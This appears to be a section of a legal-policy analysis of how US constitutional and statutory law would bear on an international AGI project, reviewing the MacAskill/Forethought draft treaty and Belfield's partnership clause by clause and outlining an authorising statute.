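**Hardware or weights on allied soil.** An ally that holds a complete copy of the weights, and the computers to run them, could keep using the model after a break with the United States. American courts and officials could not simply retrieve the copy. Equipment on an ally's territory can also give that ally leverage. In July 1975, after Congress stopped arms sales to Turkey over its invasion of Cyprus, Turkey suspended most American operations at bases on its soil. Congress eased the embargo that October and lifted it in 1978.

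Physical custody of a copy protects an ally's access to the existing model but not to its successors. The United States could withhold updates, technical help and licences for replacement chips, and the old model would soon be outdated. An ally that held only part of a split key could not run the model alone. Using the copy after the agreement ended might also break the ally's promises about retransfer and permitted uses.

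### How quickly could each instrument end?

The table runs from the quickest reversal to the slowest.

| Instrument | Who can end it | How quickly | What the ally has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinding arrangement | The president or the department that made it | The same day | A political complaint |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Usually after the notice in its terms | An international claim if the United States breaks those terms |
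| Congressional-executive agreement or Article II treaty with no limit on exit | The president, on the executive branch's view | Often six months to a year | The same claim, plus any American statute that remains in force |
| Either agreement with a NATO-style restriction | Congress, or two thirds of the senators present; a president might try alone | The time needed to win a vote, plus any notice period | A stronger case in court if someone has standing |
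| A role written into a statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Usually months or years | Possible enforcement until repeal |

Congress can override the domestic effect of any of these agreements without waiting for a notice period to end. Contracts and physical custody do not fit the ranking, because the United States can stop cooperating at once but must then pay damages under a contract, or leave the ally with a working model if the ally has custody of one.

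A treaty may be easier for a president to reverse than a statute, even though it needs more votes in the Senate. A president may be able to withdraw from a treaty by sending a letter, but cannot repeal a statute alone. An ally worried mainly about the next president should therefore want its role written into a statute, even if it also has a treaty.

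## What would one complete proposal need, clause by clause?

Forethought's proposal for an international project includes a draft treaty in plain English, so each term can be checked against American law. An act of Congress could authorise most of the plan, but two constitutional objections would probably remain even with both a statute and a treaty. One is to the organisation's power over American companies' own training runs, and the other is to allied control over models that the armed forces use.

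The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the proposal and reposted it as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The main text and the draft treaty differ in places, as the table shows.

| Clause | Forethought's terms | Must it change? |
|---|---|---|
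| Members | Nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, and companies may join | Yes, on access to chips |
| Votes | In proportion to equity: 52 percent for the United States, 15 percent for the other founders together, 10 percent for countries in good standing and 23 percent for later buyers. Companies get no votes | Yes, on which shares count |
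| Decisions | A simple majority for most. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, in the main text only, two thirds of the founders | Yes |
| Outside training | Members train models above 10^27 operations only with the organisation's approval | Yes |
| Ownership | The organisation owns its models and shares profits in proportion to investment | No, but funding terms must |
| Data centres | Half the computing is in the United States and half in other founding countries. In the main text, every founder's leaders can use a kill switch | Yes |
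| Model weights | In the main text, each founder holds part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of founders must agree to decrypt them | Yes |
| Military use | No separate rule, only a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or persecute people on its soil | Yes |
| Amendment and exit | Two thirds of the votes can amend the treaty. It has no withdrawal terms | Yes |

### Joining and voting

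A president could negotiate membership but would need a statute to pay for it. With that statute, no strong constitutional objection to membership itself would remain. A treaty would add little, since the United States joined the World Bank by statute. The draft's promise that members can buy frontier chips needs rewriting, because the draft also invites China to join, and selling China those chips would conflict with American export controls.

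> Members may buy chips under the exporting country's licensing rules.

The voting clause also needs a statute. In OLC's view, allied delegates who vote on a separate organisation's business are not officers of the United States. Yoo's objection would be weak if those votes did not bind Americans directly. A treaty would not change either point.

The draft treaty's two-thirds rule could let the United States pass major decisions alone. The United States holds 52 percent of the equity. If all the equity carries votes, it needs almost 15 more percentage points, and the other founders hold exactly 15 together. Without votes from later members, almost any founder could then block a major decision. But companies cannot vote their shares, and some shares may remain unsold. If these shares, which make up 23 percent of the equity, are not counted, the United States holds 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent,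 and needs no other support. The main text prevents this by also requiring six of the nine founders to agree, so the treaty should include that condition.

> A major decision needs two thirds of the votes that governments hold and the consent of six founders.

The allies could collectively veto major decisions, including hiring a developer, setting limits on the model's values, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

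### Training outside the project

The outside-training clause raises the hardest constitutional problem. The organisation would approve large training runs, check that they did not produce a model able to meaningfully automate AI research, and adjust the threshold over time.

The president could promise that federal agencies would respect the limit, but could not impose it on private companies without Congress. A statute could bind those companies, and a treaty would strengthen the commitment for military models. Even with both, opponents could argue that an international body was deciding what American companies may do and changing the rule without a new vote in Congress. *NRDC v. EPA* left open whether Congress can authorise an international body to do this.

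The clause would be safer if an American official made the final decision:

> Congress sets the training limit, and an American official licenses any run above it. The official may grant a licence only if the organisation consents. The organisation may refuse only on listed safety grounds, with written reasons. A new limit applies in the United States only if Congress adopts it.

This gives the allies a statutory veto instead of joint control. The tobacco and tribal-casino cases support such a veto, though no court has approved one for a foreign government.

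Countries that broke the training rules would lose AI-related trade. The president could impose much of this penalty under export-control and emergency-powers laws, but a vote by the organisation would not by itself substitute for the findings those laws require. A statute would provide a firmer legal basis, and Congress's power over foreign commerce would overcome most constitutional objections.

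### Money and ownership

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. On current trends, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The American share of one such run would be $520 billion, about ten times what Congress provided for chips in 2022. Neither the president nor a treaty can appropriate that money, so the agreement needs another sentence:

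> Each member's payments depend on funds approved under its own law.

The ownership clause can stay. If the organisation pays for new models itself, they never become federal property, which is how Intelsat avoided the Property Clause. Contributing an existing federal model would require a statute or perhaps a treaty. Unless Congress provided otherwise, the American share of the profits would go to the Treasury, as the U.S. Code requires for income that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund distribute to the United States.

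### Kill switches and split weights

Under the main text, the British prime minister could switch off a project data centre in Texas. The president could not give Britain that power over a company's site without the company's consent or a statute. Congress could grant that power over the organisation's own machines, and a treaty would make the commitment harder to abandon. The commander-in-chief objection would remain if American forces depended on those machines.

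MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He suggests letting each founding government own some of the chips and destroy its own chips if others break the agreement. That is also easier to defend legally, because each government would act only on its own property.

> Each founder may shut down the project computers that it owns.

For the weights, MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method that splits a key so that a set number of parts can rebuild it while fewer reveal nothing. His rule requires six of the nine founders but does not say that the United States must be one of them. Six allies could therefore decrypt the model against American wishes. A small change would fix this and still stop the United States from taking the model alone:

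> Decryption needs the consent of six founders, including the United States.

The executive branch could probably permit this split for an unclassified model under current export rules. A permanent commitment should have a statute behind it, and a treaty would help in the same way it would for the switches. Nuclear-weapons data would have to stay out of the model.

### Military use

A president could promise without Congress not to use a model in certain ways, and Congress could ban defined uses. A treaty would suit a lasting limit better, since the Senate expects to approve limits that are militarily significant. But the draft's promise about sovereignty is vague enough to cover an ordinary intelligence operation abroad. The allies' veto over deployment might also apply to the Pentagon, and the objection that this interferes with the president's power as commander in chief could remain even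 if the veto were authorized by statute, and perhaps even by treaty.

> The organisation votes only on civilian deployment. Each member's own law bans any use of the models to launch nuclear weapons, and each member decides for itself on other defence uses.

Allies would lose a formal say over the uses that may worry them most. The split key would still let them withhold the weights, so the Pentagon would probably want models of its own. The training clause would then need a defence exception, which would weaken the monopoly MacAskill wants the project to have.

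### Amendments, the end date and leaving

With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could block any amendment. The greater risk is that a president's delegate would vote for one that Congress opposed. For the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, the U.S. Code forbids anyone to accept an amendment for the United States without authorisation from Congress. The AI agreement could recognise a similar rule:

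> An amendment binds a member only after that member approves it under its own law.

The draft sets up an interim arrangement. Members must agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. A president could agree to negotiate the permanent arrangement, but new American obligations would need further approval from Congress or the Senate. The draft also lacks an exit clause, which should set a notice period and specify what happens to a departing member's money, chips and part of the key. Neither the interim clause nor an exit clause raises a serious constitutional objection.

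### The author's doubts and other criticism

MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. He also worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and concedes that his plan's founding group leaves out most of the world.

There seems to be little published legal criticism of MacAskill's proposal or Belfield's. Forethought's own study of Intelsat warns that sharing technology with military uses could be legally difficult even if governments agreed to it. American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems. The study suggests that limiting membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would reduce the problem. But that limit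 would exclude Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany, which MacAskill includes because the chip supply chain depends on them.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI*, which discusses agreements on advanced AI more generally, warns that monitoring could be intrusive and that promises to share benefits might not last. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that governments could agree on a treaty organisation quickly. These objections are mainly practical, and a well-drafted American statute would not remove them.

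### Belfield's partnership with private developers

Belfield proposes a looser arrangement among the United States, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. He expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying and consulting the others. Allies would have no explicit decision rights, but they could object or withdraw their money, chips and researchers. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

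His main model is the F-35 programme, in which the F-35 Joint Program Office, a US government office, carries out a memorandum among the partner countries. A president could probably start a small AI version with existing research funds and a promise to consult.

This plan avoids most of the constitutional difficulties. It gives allies no votes or vetoes, so it raises few problems under the Appointments Clause or the nondelegation rule. Because the government would hire an existing company, Congress would not need to create one by statute, and a model that the company owns is not federal property. However, allies would depend on American goodwill, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in September 2026.

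Belfield's plan has its own legal problems, starting with chip supply. He would eventually bring most frontier training into the partnership by having chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively. He identifies the Defense Production Act as the main law the government might use, since it can make companies fill government orders first. But the act lets the president control a material's general distribution only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption to the market. A new statute would be a safer basis for a permanent claim on the best chips. If participating companies helped decide which rivals got chips, those rivals could cite *Carter Coal* to challenge the arrangement.

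Sharing the finished model would also be difficult. Belfield suggests either hosted access or sending the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, which could adapt them for local users. Each transfer of weights would be an export, and the developer would have to agree to it. Accepting allied money would require a statute if it went to the US government, or a security review if it bought an influential stake in the developer.

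Belfield also includes Taiwan, which the United States does not recognise as a state. Agreements with Taiwan go through the American Institute in Taiwan under a 1979 statute, so Taiwan could not simply sign the same treaty as Japan. A separate agreement would be possible, but China would probably object.

Belfield ranks his plan last on feasibility, behind purely private and purely national projects. He concedes that it would concentrate power and need strong oversight by Congress and the courts. He also assumes that progress will keep depending on very large amounts of computing. If methods that needed less computing worked as well, controlling chips would achieve much less.

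### A minimum authorising statute

Congress can authorise a project before negotiators finish the agreement, as it did with ITER in 2005. Under the original provision in the U.S. Code (2014), the agreement had to define the American contribution, protect the United States from cost overruns on other members' components, and give it full access to data and a role in collective decisions. The government could not spend money on construction until 120 days after Congress received the agreement.

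AIP's *United States Initials ITER Agreement* (2006) reports that officials initialled the text in May 2006, which began that review. The United States signed the agreement later that year, according to US ITER's *2025 ITER Project* (2025). The current statute, which FindLaw reproduces, authorises American participation as the ITER agreement provides.

A statute for the revised Forethought plan would need at least eight parts. A statute for Belfield's partnership could omit the parts on the international organisation and the allied consent rule, but it would need a part on chips.

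1. **Legal shape.** The president may join a separate international organisation on listed minimum terms, after a 120-day review by Congress. The organisation may run its own computers and staff but may not give orders to people or companies in the United States.

2. **Appointment and removal.** The president appoints the American delegate with the Senate's consent and may dismiss the delegate at any time. Allies choose their own delegates. The U.S. Code has a similar appointment rule for the American governor of the World Bank. Congress could add an American expert board with power to block training runs, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes, but after *Slaughter* the president would probably have to be free to dismiss its members.

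3. **Allied consent.** Consent covers only named civilian acts, such as licensing a private training run above the limit. A refusal needs a listed safety reason in writing. If the organisation does not answer within 60 days, the American official may proceed.

4. **Funding and receipts.** Congress appropriates several years of contributions and caps any compensation the United States might owe. Allied money paid to the US government goes into a special Treasury account. A 2023 law in the U.S. Code does this for Australian contributions to submarine work under AUKUS. The president can spend the money without further authorisation but must send Congress a plan 30 days before using it.

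5. **Disclosure.** Approved staff and sites in member countries get a licence exemption, with listed grounds for suspending it and a deadline for review. Nuclear-weapons data stays out, and companies must agree before officials share their trade secrets. For exports that need a licence, Congress could copy the AUKUS rule in the U.S. Code that sets a 30-day target for decisions on applications related to agreements between governments.

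6. **Ownership.** The organisation owns the models it pays for. The energy secretary may lend it listed federal computers and license federal models to it, but needs another act of Congress to give any of them away.

7. **Reports to Congress.** The president reports every major decision within 30 days, with a classified section if necessary. The American delegate may not vote for new financial obligations or a change in the organisation's purpose without Congress's approval. The U.S. Code's *Specific actions requiring Congressional authorization* sets a similar limit for an international fund.

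8. **Exit.** The United States gives one year's notice, and the president needs Congress's approval to leave. That condition copies the untested NATO restriction, so the statute should also say what happens if a president ignores it. Allies would get back their unspent money, and their rights under export-control law would continue until Congress repealed them.
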